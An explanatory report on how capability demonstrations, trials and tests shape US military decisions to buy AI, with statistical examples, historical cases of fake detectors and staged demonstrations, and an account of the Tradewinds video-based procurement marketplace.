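# How capability demonstrations influence military and government decisions to adopt AI

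## How armed forces buy AI, and what counts as a demonstration, a pilot or a test

A capability demonstration is an event where someone shows a system doing a task to persuade or inform people who may buy or adopt it. Armed forces and civil agencies often decide to adopt artificial intelligence after seeing it work, whether in a company's pitch, a contest between vendors, a trial period with real staff, or a war. What a buyer can learn varies a good deal among these occasions. A buyer who mistakes one for another may pay for a system that works only under the conditions its maker chose for showing it.

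The United States is the easiest country to study because so many of its purchasing rules and audits are public. Its Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War. The newer name appears on official papers such as the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), while congressional auditors and many rules still in force use the older one. Here, "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

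### From a stated need to full production

*Defense Acquisitions* (2014), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes three steps in acquiring a US weapon: officials document what the forces need, find money for it in the budget, and then develop and buy the system.

On 15 January 2026 the Pentagon replaced JCIDS, its process for stating and reviewing military needs, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Under JCIDS, a council of senior officers from the services had reviewed proposed needs since 2003. The new process concentrates on operational problems that the services share and on what the combatant commands need, according to AFACPO, a website on Air Force acquisition. Congress pushed the same way in the defence act for 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* gives the aim as seeking solutions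 from industry "rather than prescribing exquisite systems to be built". These changes probably give demonstrations more weight. When officials state a problem instead of writing a detailed specification, they can't judge products by checking them against the specification, and the obvious alternative is to watch the products work.

After the military states a need, the Pentagon includes funding for it in its annual budget, which Congress votes on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, complains in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that programmes must secure long-term funding before the Pentagon knows what the military needs.

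Development then passes three gates. Milestone A opens the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks, Milestone B opens full engineering development, and Milestone C opens production. At each gate a senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme continues. Major programmes usually spend research and development money until Milestone C and procurement money only afterwards (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Production begins with small batches, called "low-rate initial production". By law, the largest programmes may not go beyond those batches until the Pentagon's operational test office has reported to the Secretary and to Congress. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's main instruction on such testing, repeats this requirement. A misleading demonstration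 does more damage at each successive gate. Before Milestone A it wastes some research money, but by the full-production decision it can lead the military to fill depots with equipment that does not work.

The United States is also changing who manages acquisition programmes. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* describes the "sweeping reforms" that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025. One result is a new kind of manager, the portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programmes and can make trade-offs among them. The U.S. Air Force gave its programme executives this title in July 2026 and divided authority and resources by mission area.

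The average major programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and most AI software would change beyond recognition in that time. Since 2020 the Pentagon has therefore offered six routes, or "pathways", of which the one with Milestones A to C is the slowest. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) describes the faster routes for weapons. An urgent programme should deliver in under two years. A "middle tier" programme has five years either to build a prototype that troops can use or to field proven technology, with production of the latter beginning within six months. Software has its own pathway, and the remaining two cover business systems and services. A programme may combine pathways. The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle team, for example, developed the hardware on the middle tier and the software on the software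 pathway.

### Buying software, or access to a model

A weapon programme builds up to one large, expensive decision, the order for full production. Software has no equivalent, because copies cost almost nothing and the product keeps changing. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a team on the software pathway must deliver a first usable version within a year of committing the money, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. Testers decide how thoroughly to test each release according to how much the mission depends on it. Adopting software therefore involves many small decisions, such as whether to issue another release or add another thousand users.

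Buying access to a general-purpose model can be simpler still. Such a model, for example a large language model, is trained for many tasks rather than for one military use. The buyer takes out a licence or pays for use, and the vendor may continue to run and change the model. The Pentagon already buys ordinary software in bulk this way. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports a $9.7 billion agreement with Dell in May 2026 for Microsoft products and services, and another with Oracle for $7 billion. Neither is a purchase of AI as such, but products bought this way can include a model. Because nothing is manufactured, there is no first production batch to test. If the Pentagon buys the access as a service, the Department of Defense instruction requires operational testing only where the service affects what troops can do in the field, and directs that testing mainly at cyber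 defence and at whether systems work together. A pilot or a good showcase may then provide most of the evidence available.

### Six kinds of event and six questions

Only some of the words for these events have official meanings, and the meanings overlap.

A showcase is a demonstration whose content and conditions the vendor chooses, such as a pitch video or a trade-show display. In a competitive trial several vendors' systems attempt the same tasks and the buyer compares the results. A prototype project is a legal category more than a type of event: under US defence law it may be a proof of concept, a pilot of commercial technology or a demonstration of operational utility. A pilot is limited use of a system by real staff in real work, before anyone decides on wider adoption. (So a pilot can also be a prototype project, if the Pentagon pays for it under that law.)

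The two kinds of test have firmer definitions. A developmental test, usually done during design, checks whether a system meets its technical specification. An operational test checks whether typical users can use the system to carry out their mission under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense instruction requires operational tests to use the version meant for the field, or one close to it. It also requires each service's operational test agency to be independent and to report directly to the head of the service.

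The Pentagon uses "operational demonstration" to mean a kind of operational test for middle-tier programmes, not a showcase. If the system is going straight into regular use, testers must plan the demonstration as strictly as a full initial operational test. If the system is moving to another acquisition pathway, they give only a preliminary evaluation.

Labels are therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to ask who set the conditions, who operated the system, who scored it, who keeps the data, how many attempts it made, and whether it faced an opponent or a disturbance such as bad weather or a jammed radio link. The table gives the usual answers, but individual events can differ, and a strict competitive trial can be more informative than a lax developmental test.

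| Event | Who sets the conditions | Who operates the system | Who scores it | Who keeps the data | How many attempts | Opponent or disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showcase | Vendor | Vendor's staff | No one formally; the audience forms an impression | Vendor | Unknown; the audience sees the best | Only if the vendor wants one |
| Competitive trial | Buyer, with the same tasks for all | Usually each vendor's staff | Buyer | Buyer has the scores; vendors often keep their own logs | Few, with the number fixed beforehand | If the buyer includes one |
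| Prototype project | Buyer and vendor, by agreement | Vendor's engineers, often with some troops | Buyer, against agreed goals | Depends on the agreement | Many, while the design changes | Varies |
| Pilot | The daily work | Real staff | Often no one; managers count use and ask for opinions | The unit, the vendor or both | Very many, mostly without a known right answer | Whatever the work happens to bring |
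| Developmental test | Test engineers, from the specification | Engineers or trained testers | Test team, against the specification | Programme office and test team | Many, under controlled conditions | Disturbances, often one at a time |
| Operational test | Independent test agency | Typical military users | Independent test agency | Government test organisations and programme office | Enough for a statistical judgement, under a plan written beforehand | Yes, as realistic as the agency can make it |

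The data column shows whether anyone can check the entries in the other columns. For operational tests, the Department of Defense instruction requires a shared data store that records the conditions of each test and any departure from the plan. If testers lose required data, the test does not count as complete unless the operational test office waives the requirement. A company making a demonstration video has no comparable obligation.

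### One tool at all six events

A company might demonstrate an AI tool that finds vehicles in drone video by playing a two-minute film at a trade show. In the film, a convoy crosses a desert road at noon, with no driver trying to hide, and the tool draws a box around every truck. The company's engineers filmed the convoy, ran the software and picked the clip. Visitors learn that the tool can do this at least once, but not how many clips the engineers threw away.

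The Army next invites five companies to a competitive trial. Officers choose forty clips, mark the vehicles in them beforehand and keep the answers secret. Each company runs its own tool, and the officers count the vehicles it finds and its false alarms. This makes the comparison fair, and the companies can no longer leave out the hard clips. But the engineers who built each tool still operate it, and if all forty clips come from one range in summer, the winner may perform poorly in snow.

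Our company wins and signs an agreement for a prototype project to fit the tool to the Army's own drones and ground stations. For six months, its engineers and a few soldiers fly the drones, repair what breaks and retrain the model. They make hundreds of attempts, but the software changes between the first flight and the last, so a success rate over all the flights would not describe any single version. The agreement also settles who owns the video and the logs. If the Army's lawyer overlooks that clause, the Army may later have to ask the company for records of the product's failures.

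In the pilot, a brigade's analysts use the tool on ordinary shifts for three months. This gives the tool real users doing real work, which none of the earlier events fully provided. The brigade can report how many hours of video the tool processed, how often the analysts logged in and whether they liked it. It cannot easily report how many vehicles the tool missed, because nobody watched the same video again to count them.

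A government test team can count the tool's errors because it runs the developmental test on thousands of clips with known answers. It varies the height, angle, light and picture quality, and checks the results against the specification, which might require the tool to find nine vehicles in ten with no more than one false alarm a minute. It can also find the height at which the tool starts to fail. But test results carry over to new conditions less well for AI than for a radio or an engine, and a new camera on the drone may be enough to make earlier results doubtful. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that together make it hard for test teams to generalise from particular tests, including that a small change in the input can alter a model's output, that the output depends in complex ways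 on the training data, and that developers change the system quickly.

In the operational test, an independent agency gives the tool to an ordinary unit with ordinary training and tells the unit to find an enemy company in time to strike it. Other troops play the enemy, parking under trees, throwing nets over their trucks, setting out decoys and jamming the video link. The vendor's engineers may help only as much as they would in a real war. The agency judges how well the unit performs with the tool, whereas the developmental testers judged the tool alone. A tool that finds nine vehicles in ten can still fail this test if the analysts stop trusting it after the third decoy or if the warning arrives after the trucks have left.

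### Technology readiness levels

Officials often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9. In the version GAO uses, scientists have observed a basic principle at level 1 and have a proof of concept at level 3. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they do so in more realistic surroundings. Level 6 requires a prototype in a relevant environment, which can be a good simulation, and level 7 requires one in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. At level 8 the finished system works in its final form, and GAO's example is developmental testing. At level 9 the system has succeeded under mission conditions, "such as those encountered in operational test and evaluation".

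The vehicle finder might reach level 6 on recorded video and level 7 on its first good flight aboard an Army drone. The scale is looser than the six questions here, because the definitions of levels 6 and 7 require a demonstration but not an opponent, and they don't specify how many attempts are needed or who scores them. A programme office could honestly report level 7 after a few flights in fine weather. The higher levels also depend on a system having a final form, which is a poor fit for a model that its developer retrains every few months.

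A low number is still a useful warning. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, although the route is meant to deliver something usable within five years. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight have technologies that need further development. GAO recommended that programmes on the fast routes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

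## How much a successful demonstration proves

An official who rates a system at level 7 after a few good flights could conclude that a machine can do the task at all, that this system does it reliably, or that it will keep doing it in service. One success can establish the first conclusion. Showing reliability takes many attempts, and showing that the system will work in service also requires conditions as realistic as those of an operational test. Officials can easily treat evidence for one conclusion as proof of the next. The US Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, for example, won its contract after early trials, but the Pentagon cancelled it after more realistic ones.

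### How many successes are enough

Suppose an AI-guided interceptor hits five drones in five attempts. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would hit over thousands of attempts, might be 100%, or it might be much lower if luck played a part. To estimate how low the rate could plausibly be, statisticians usually find the rate at which five straight hits would have only a 5% chance of happening. If the true rate is p, that chance is p⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.55. Statisticians call this 55% a "95% lower bound" on the success rate. Five hits in five attempts are therefore compatible with an interceptor that misses almost half the time.

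The same formula works for any unbroken run of successes:

| Attempts, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show with 95% confidence that an interceptor is at least 90% reliable, a buyer needs 29 attempts without a failure. That is the shortest run of hits that an interceptor with exactly 90% reliability would achieve less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the interceptor misses once, the buyer needs 46 attempts in total, and few companies would fire that many missiles for one demonstration.

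These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of AI. A tool that recognises a truck in one frame of a video will nearly always recognise it in the next, so 29 successes on 29 frames of the same convoy provide little more evidence than one success. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so successes on 29 separate convoys on desert roads at noon would support a claim only about those conditions.

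### Choosing the best of many

Buyers usually look at the vendor that did best, or the one that other people are talking about, rather than one picked at random, and this changes how much a successful demonstration proves.

Suppose 20 vendors offer interceptors, each with a true success rate of 60%, and each makes five attempts. The chance that a given vendor hits all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)²⁰, or about 80%. So the buyer will probably see a perfect score, although no vendor is better than the others. If the winner makes five more attempts, it will hit three on average and has an 8% chance of another perfect score.

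The 55% bound no longer holds for a winner chosen this way. If every vendor's true rate were 50%, below that bound, at least one would still score five out of five 47% of the time. A rough correction is to divide the 5% by the number of vendors, which lowers the bound from 55% to about 30%. A better remedy, if the buyer has the resources, is to discard the winner's first score and retest the winner on new tasks.

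A single company that films many attempts and shows the best produces the same effect, and a buyer who doesn't know how many attempts there were can't correct for it.

### How far a scripted success should move a buyer

Even an honest count of successes may be almost no evidence that a system is good if a bad system would have succeeded too. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the successes should raise confidence in the system.

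Suppose a buyer thinks that 300 of every 1,000 products on the market are good enough for service and the other 700 are weak. A vendor gives a scripted demonstration, with a route, targets and lighting that its engineers have rehearsed. Say 95% of good products pass such a demonstration, but so do 90% of weak ones, because the engineers write the script around what their product can do. Then 285 good products and 630 weak ones pass. A successful demonstration should therefore raise the buyer's confidence that the product is good from 30% to only 285/915, or 31%.

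If the buyer picks the targets instead and reveals nothing beforehand, perhaps 80% of good systems pass and only 10% of weak ones. Then 240 good products and 70 weak ones pass, and confidence that a passing product is good should rise to 77%. These pass rates are invented, but with any rates, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the good systems' pass rate to the weak systems'. That ratio is 95 to 90 in the scripted demonstration and 8 to 1 when the buyer picks the targets, so passing the harder test is far better evidence, even though fewer good systems pass it.

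Repeating the scripted demonstration adds almost no information, since a weak system that passed once will probably pass again. A failure is more informative. Only 15 of the good products fail the scripted demonstration, compared with 70 of the weak ones, so a buyer who sees a failure should lower the estimated chance that the product is good from 30% to about 18%.

### Bomb detectors and blind tests

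In the most extreme cases, the product did not work at all. From the early 1990s, several companies sold handheld devices that supposedly found explosives, drugs or hidden people at a distance. *Expertise side-lined*, Reyes-Galindo's history of the trade, describes them as in effect dowsing rods. A typical one was a plastic handle with an antenna that swung freely. Small hand movements, which the user may not notice, are enough to swing it. Because of this ideomotor effect, as psychologists call it, even a sincere operator will find the explosive if they know where it is.

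In 1998 the US Department of Energy asked Sandia National Laboratories to test one of these devices, the DKL LifeGuard, which its maker advertised as a detector of living people. The testers put five large crates in a row, 30 feet apart, and a volunteer hid in one of them. A senior manager of the company operated the device from 50 feet away. In the first round the manager could see which crate the volunteer entered, and he was right ten times out of ten. The odds of doing that by guessing are about one in ten million, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the device worked.

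The testers then hid the volunteer's location from the manager and from themselves. The volunteer followed a sealed random schedule, and nobody learned the results until the end. The manager took much longer over each scan than before and was right six times in 25. Someone guessing would be right five times on average, and would be right six or more times in about 38% of such tests. He blamed the sharp edges of the crates, though the company had claimed in its literature that the device "penetrates all forms of camouflaging".

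This was a double-blind test, so neither the operator nor the observers knew the answer. In a single-blind test, the observers know it and may give it away with a glance or a pause, or score doubtful cases generously.

Sandia's staff saw the same pattern when they tested the MOLE, an explosives detector, in 2002. According to Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors* (2013), the device scored perfectly when the operator could see the explosive and performed at chance when the operator could not. The National Institute of Justice records that it was right in six of 20 blind trials, where guessing would get about five right. The makers withdrew the MOLE, but a very similar detector, the GT200, soon went on sale.

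A blind test helps only the buyers who hear of it and act on it. In 2005 the US Navy tested the Sniffex, a Bulgarian-invented explosives detector marketed by a Texas company, in two days of double-blind trials. It was right 23% of the time and did not react when two trucks carrying half a ton of explosives passed within 20 feet, according to Grabell and Case (2007), in *Irving-based firm's device, stock trades under scrutiny*. The company's chief executive called the result "an utter failure" but blamed explosive residue at the test range and said the device had passed other tests. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that he had issued 33 press releases with false information about tests and the company's finances. Yet in January 2007 the US Special Operations Command Pacific bought eight of the detectors for about $48,000. The command would not tell the reporters whether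 it had known of the Navy's report.

The best-known of these devices is the ADE 651. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold more than 7,000 detectors from this family, mostly to Iraq, at $2,500 to $30,000 each. They cost him under $50 apiece, and he had modelled them on a gadget for finding golf balls. In *R -v- James McCormick* (Hone, 2013), the judge who sentenced him to ten years in prison concluded that they detected explosives no better than chance.

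It isn't clear that demonstrations sold the devices. View from LL2's *R v McCormick*, a blog post on the trial, quotes a US inspector general's report in which an Iraqi official says that 75% of the contract's value went to kickbacks, and officials who take bribes don't need to be convinced that a device works. The soldiers at the checkpoints did believe in it, according to Hone, so salesmanship and displays may have influenced the users more than the buyers.

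Major General Jehad al-Jabiri, who ran Iraq's bomb-disposal directorate, had a policeman demonstrate the ADE 651, a device sold as a bomb detector, for a newspaper reporter. The demonstration was poor evidence that the device worked because the weapons it was supposed to find were in plain sight. Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* points out that the general could simply have hidden them. The article's author offered him a million dollars if the device passed a double-blind test. Al-Jabiri applied a different standard, saying, "Whether it's magic or scientific, what I care about is it detects bombs".

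Iraq's interior minister credited the ADE 651 bomb detector with finding more than 700 car bombs, Reyes-Galindo reports. To judge the detector by that number, one would need to know how many cars the police searched, how many bombs they would have found without it, and how many they missed. At least one car bomb, which killed 155 people, had passed a checkpoint that used the device. Early claims for the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War lacked similar information.

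Thai officers defended the GT200 in much the same way, saying they had often found real weapons with it. When Thailand's government ran a double-blind test in 2010, the device was right 20% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The director of the country's forensic institute said her staff would buy no more of the devices but would keep using the ones they had.

### Dennis Montgomery's software

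The detectors could seem to work as long as the operator knew the answer. In the case of Dennis Montgomery, a Californian programmer, somebody allegedly supplied the answer on purpose. After the September 2001 attacks, Montgomery told US officials that his software could recognise people and weapons in drone video and read al-Qaeda messages hidden in Al Jazeera television broadcasts. *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (Lichtblau and Risen, 2011) reports that he and his associates received more than $20 million in government contracts.

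Military officers once gathered at the offices of Montgomery's company, eTreppid, to see the recognition software. Montgomery walked around a field outside with a toy bazooka, and a picture of a bazooka appeared on the officers' screen. His business partner, Warren Trepp, later told the FBI that an employee had put the picture there, according to a book by the journalist James Risen that Contreras (2016) recounts in *Montgomery v. Risen*. In this account, two employees waited at a computer in an empty office. Montgomery used a hidden phone to make one of their phones beep, and an employee then pressed a key that put the picture on the screen.

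Montgomery denies staging the demonstration. He says that the employees lied and that the Air Force had verified his tests in a report. He sued Risen for defamation and lost. According to Justia's *Montgomery v. Risen* (2017), the appeal judges found that he had produced "virtually no evidence" that the software worked as he had said, which is weaker than finding that he staged the demonstration.

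If Trepp's story is true, the officers saw a live, outdoor, long-range demonstration that looked much more convincing than a film at a trade show. They could see the man and the screen, but not what connected them. Choosing the object themselves would not have helped, because Montgomery would still have known what he was carrying and could have signalled it. To rule that out, an officer would have had to carry the object, out of sight of everyone from the company, while another officer sat with the computer.

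The Al Jazeera software was harder to check because nobody had a broadcast known to contain a hidden message to test it on. In December 2003 its output led President George W. Bush to stop several flights bound for the United States. Some of the flights were French, and the French government had a technology firm examine the software's method. According to the book, the firm concluded that the broadcasts had too few pixels to hold the codes. When nobody can check a system's answers, the only available test may be to examine how it is supposed to produce them.

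In 2003 CIA officials came to think that the technology was fake, but they apparently didn't tell the Special Operations Command, which had a contract with eTreppid. In 2006 several employees told investigators that Montgomery had manipulated tests. The Air Force approved a further $3 million deal in 2009, although its contracting officer knew that other agencies were sceptical. It cancelled the deal that May because the work fell short of expectations. According to Daub's report for the US broadcaster PBS, Risen blames secrecy and a lack of accountability for letting Montgomery go from agency to agency. Secrecy also stops buyers from asking previous customers about the technology, which is the simplest protection against a rigged demonstration.

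### Why AI demonstrations mislead more easily

An AI demonstration can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In its 2025 guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense distinguishes programs that follow rules written by people, which it considers "just software", from machine learning, in which a model learns its own procedure from examples. The department warns that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

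Model outputs are unpredictable in practice. Many language models choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce a correct battle plan on one run and a plan that leaves out a bridge on the next. A missile maker who wants a better result has to pay for another missile, but a software vendor can just run the model again. If a model succeeds on 30% of runs, a presenter who tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one good run to show. The buyer should therefore fix the number of runs beforehand and count them all. A vendor can often switch the randomness off, but then ten runs on the same question amount to one attempt, and the buyer learns more by rewording the question.

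Rewording matters because models can be sensitive to small changes in their input. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes can say something about fifteen. But a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters (internal numbers set during training), and the guidebook notes that these generally have no straightforward interpretation, so nobody can tell from them where the model will fail. A presenter who has used the system for months knows which questions and camera angles suit it, and may choose them out of habit rather than dishonesty. The audience can't tell whether those inputs are typical, but it can ask to supply its own.

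Even the audience's own questions may have been in the model's training data. Developers train large models on huge collections of text and images, and if these include the test questions, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only half of the other 40. It scores 80%, although its success rate on new questions is 50%. This resembles the LifeGuard operator's ten out of ten, except that here the test is not blind even if nobody in the room knows the answers. A vendor may not know exactly what its model was trained on. The safest questions are ones that the buyer writes after training has finished and has never published.

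A demonstration may also rely on hidden human help. A person can steer a supposedly autonomous robot by radio, or correct a model's answers before they reach the screen. Some good products include human helpers, so this isn't always fraud, but a buyer who doesn't know about them will misjudge the product's cost, its speed and what happens when the enemy jams the link. The buyer can test a robot by cutting its link during the demonstration. A model that runs on the vendor's servers needs its link, so the buyer could instead send it a thousand items at once, at a time the buyer chooses, and see whether the answers still come back within seconds.

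The last difficulty is that results carry over poorly to conditions unlike the training data, even if the vendor does everything right. Suppose our vehicle finder is right on 95% of desert clips and 50% of snowy ones. In a winter war where 70% of clips show snow and the rest show desert, it would be right about 64% of the time. Testing it on more desert clips would only make the 95% estimate more precise. A good demonstration therefore includes some conditions the developers did not train for, and the buyer needs to know enough about the training data to choose them.

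Military testers are still working out how to test AI. The 2025 guidebook is a first edition, and it leaves emerging problems in testing generative AI, including large language models, to later editions.

### When one success is enough

Some decisions depend only on whether something can happen. If a model finds a serious flaw in the software of an air-defence radar and engineers confirm it, the finding is valuable even if the model failed on its previous 50 tries. The engineers don't need to trust the model, because they can check its output. Likewise, an officer who sees a rival's cheap drone get past a ship's defences once, in a fair trial, has good reason to worry about those defences. Philosophers and mathematicians call such evidence an existence proof, meaning a single example that refutes the claim that there are none.

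The Homing Overlay Experiment, a US Army missile-defence project, is a good but contested example. Earlier US interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to destroy an incoming missile without them. The Army wanted to know whether an interceptor could find a warhead in space with a heat-detecting infrared sensor and destroy it by collision. The first three flights failed to do so. On 10 June 1984 the fourth hit a mock warhead more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific, at a closing speed of over four miles a second. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a history by the Army command responsible for missile defence, calls it the first "hit-to-kill" intercept of its kind.

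Nine years later, former officials alleged that the project had rigged the test. *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, a Los Angeles Times article relaying a *New York Times* report, says the alleged deception was meant for the Soviet Union but also misled Congress into spending more on missile defence. According to the Army's history, the suspected method was a radar beacon on the target that guided the interceptor to it.

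GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, confirms part of the story. The Pentagon had planned to deceive the Soviet Union by making near misses look like hits. The plan was in place for the first two flights but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not interfere with the interceptor. The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan.

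GAO found that the interceptor in the fourth flight did hit the target, and that the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target. The interceptor was guided by its own infrared sensor, not by a homing beacon. The target did carry a beacon so that it could be tracked from the ground, but the interceptor had no receiver for the signal, according to The Eagle. However, the project had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO judged this reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and concluded that the Army and the Pentagon had not misrepresented the result. It also found that they had not reported the enhancement to Congress.

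Both halves of that judgement can be right. The flight proved that an interceptor could steer itself into a warhead at such speed, and the enhancement hardly weakens that proof. Engineers refined the method in later projects, and the United States eventually deployed it in its ground-based defence against long-range missiles. But the flight was much weaker evidence that the sensor would have found an ordinary Soviet warhead, because the enhancement made the target easier to see and the Soviet Union would not have done the same for its own warheads. Members of Congress who did not know about the enhancement could not tell that the flight supported the first claim better than the second.

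The flight also did not show that the system was reliable. One hit in four attempts gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 1% on the success rate, and even that is too generous for any single version if the engineers changed the system between flights. The Army had designed the programme to resolve technical questions, and says that the three earlier flights supplied 90% of the data it needed.

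Officials described later tests less carefully. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the wider missile-defence programme, flew seven tests of experimental interceptors between January 1990 and March 1992 and called five of them successes. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) found that officials had described four of the seven inaccurately. The Army correctly reported that one interceptor's first flight had met the goals of the test plan, but wrongly reported that the interceptor had told the target apart from other objects. Officials reduced the objectives of a test of another interceptor, Brilliant Pebbles, and then called the test 90% successful.

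## From a pitch video or prototype to a production contract

Under US law, an official's judgement that a prototype succeeded can allow the Pentagon to buy the product in quantity without inviting other companies to compete. Federal agencies normally have to hold a competition before they buy, but two shortcuts matter a great deal for AI. On Tradewinds, an online marketplace, a panel's review of a short video counts as the competition. Section 4022 of Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces, lets the Pentagon go from a competitively chosen prototype straight to production. A company can use both in turn, going from a video to a prototype to a production contract.

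### Five minutes to become "awardable"

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, which opened in November 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *Tradewinds* page. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) sets out the procedure. A company submits an unclassified video of at most five minutes about one product or service. The Applied Research Institute, which manages the marketplace, checks that the video is audible, that its charts are legible and that it covers the required topics. Most videos that fail this check are too long.

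The following month, at least three assessors rate the video. The panel includes one person each from government, industry and academia. They may not rate their own products or any in which they have a financial interest, but the industry member may work for a competitor, a risk that CDAO tries to reduce by watching for inconsistent ratings. A government official makes the final decision. The panel uses four criteria:

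| Criterion | Weight | What earns a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 15% | A clear account of the problem and of how widely it affects the Pentagon |
| Accelerating the mission | 40% | A clear account of the product, with a credible technical rationale, cited data and a plan for managing risks |
| Advancing the state of the art | 35% | Something new, with evidence of its impact and a comparison with the alternatives |
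| Business model | 10% | A clear and workable way of selling and pricing the product |

These weights come from the version of the announcement that applied through April 2026. A revised version took effect on 1 May, according to a CDAO notice (2026).

The company also states its technology readiness level and its security status, such as whether it has permission to run its software on government networks, but neither counts in the rating. The rating leaves out the readiness level because the marketplace also accepts early ideas that need research money. As a result, "awardable" can describe either a laboratory experiment or a finished product.

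A company that claims level 6 or higher must include a demonstration in the video, or a case study if it sells a service. Our vehicle finder's film of a desert convoy at noon would qualify. The video is still a showcase, but unlike a trade show audience, the panel scores it and gives credit for evidence that existing customers have benefited. However, the company supplies that evidence, and the criteria don't require the assessors to try the product.

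A company that fails receives the panel's comments and can try again in any later month. The Applied Research Institute holds weekly sessions to help companies improve their videos. In Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024*, one satisfied vendor says the advice matched what a sales coach had been recommending. This help is useful to good engineers who make bad videos, but coaching and repeated attempts also make the label weaker evidence of quality. If a poor product had a 30% chance of passing each month, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in six months, even if the coaching did nothing for the video.

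Once a product is "awardable", the Pentagon can buy it without further competition, because CDAO treats the panel's review as satisfying the competition rules of several laws, including section 4022. Any eligible company could have answered the open call, and the panel judges all entries by published criteria. But the videos don't compete with one another, since the marketplace selects every one that qualifies, according to a sample memo in Tradewinds' *Acquisition Guide* (2025), written for government buyers. The assessors also don't judge the videos against any particular unit's needs. A brigade looking for a vehicle finder therefore can't infer from the label that a product beat its rivals or would work on the brigade's drones.

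The guide encourages buyers to contact companies early and says they may ask for a demonstration. In its sample correspondence, the two sides hold several discussions and agree on the work and the price eight days after the first email. A sample memo records that the office chose the product after reviewing its video, and adds, "No further market research was necessary." The guide's checklist for a prototype agreement includes funding, a fair price and the evaluation materials, but no test result. A careful buyer can still insist on a test, particularly if the first purchase is a prototype project.

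The marketplace has grown quickly:

| | To September 2024 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Videos submitted | 967 | 4,509 (September 2026) |
| Videos rated "awardable" | 395 | 1,559 (September 2026) |
| Value of contracts | Over $200 million in fiscal 2024 | $5.41 billion in all (September 2026) |
| Time to award | 51 days on average | 45 days, median (2025) |

By these figures, about 41% of submissions had passed by 2024 and about 35% by 2026. The share of products that eventually pass is probably higher, because some companies submit the same product several times. The award times are hard to compare, because a few slow purchases raise an average much more than a median. According to Tradewinds, government offices made 80 awards worth a total of $1.75 billion in 2025, an average of about $22 million each, so not all of this money goes to small experiments. None of the figures measures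 how well the products worked afterwards.

Other agencies have adopted the idea. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, now has its own marketplace, which collects videos monthly, uses the same "awardable" label and allows unlimited resubmissions.

### What counts as a prototype, and as success

Section 4022 concerns other transaction agreements, which the US government makes outside its standard procurement rules. Officials and companies negotiate the terms almost from scratch, including who owns the data and how much the company must reveal about its costs. Congress first allowed such agreements in 1989, for research by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the Defense Department.

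The definition of a prototype project is very broad. The text as of September 2026, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, covers proofs of concept, pilots of commercial technology and demonstrations of operational utility. It also covers business processes, reverse engineering to replace obsolete parts, and agile development, in which programmers release software in small steps.

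A new missile or a trial of an off-the-shelf chatbot in a headquarters can qualify as a prototype project. The project must also meet one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part; all the significant participants are small or nontraditional businesses; someone other than the federal government pays at least a third of the cost; or a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement. A nontraditional contractor is one that has not recently done Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards, so it can be a large, established company. GAO lists Microsoft as one.

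After a prototype project, the Pentagon may give the participants a follow-on production award, which is a contract or agreement to produce or keep using what the project demonstrated. It can skip a new competition if it chose the participants competitively and they "successfully completed the prototype project". For a follow-on award above $100 million, a senior official must also determine in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress.

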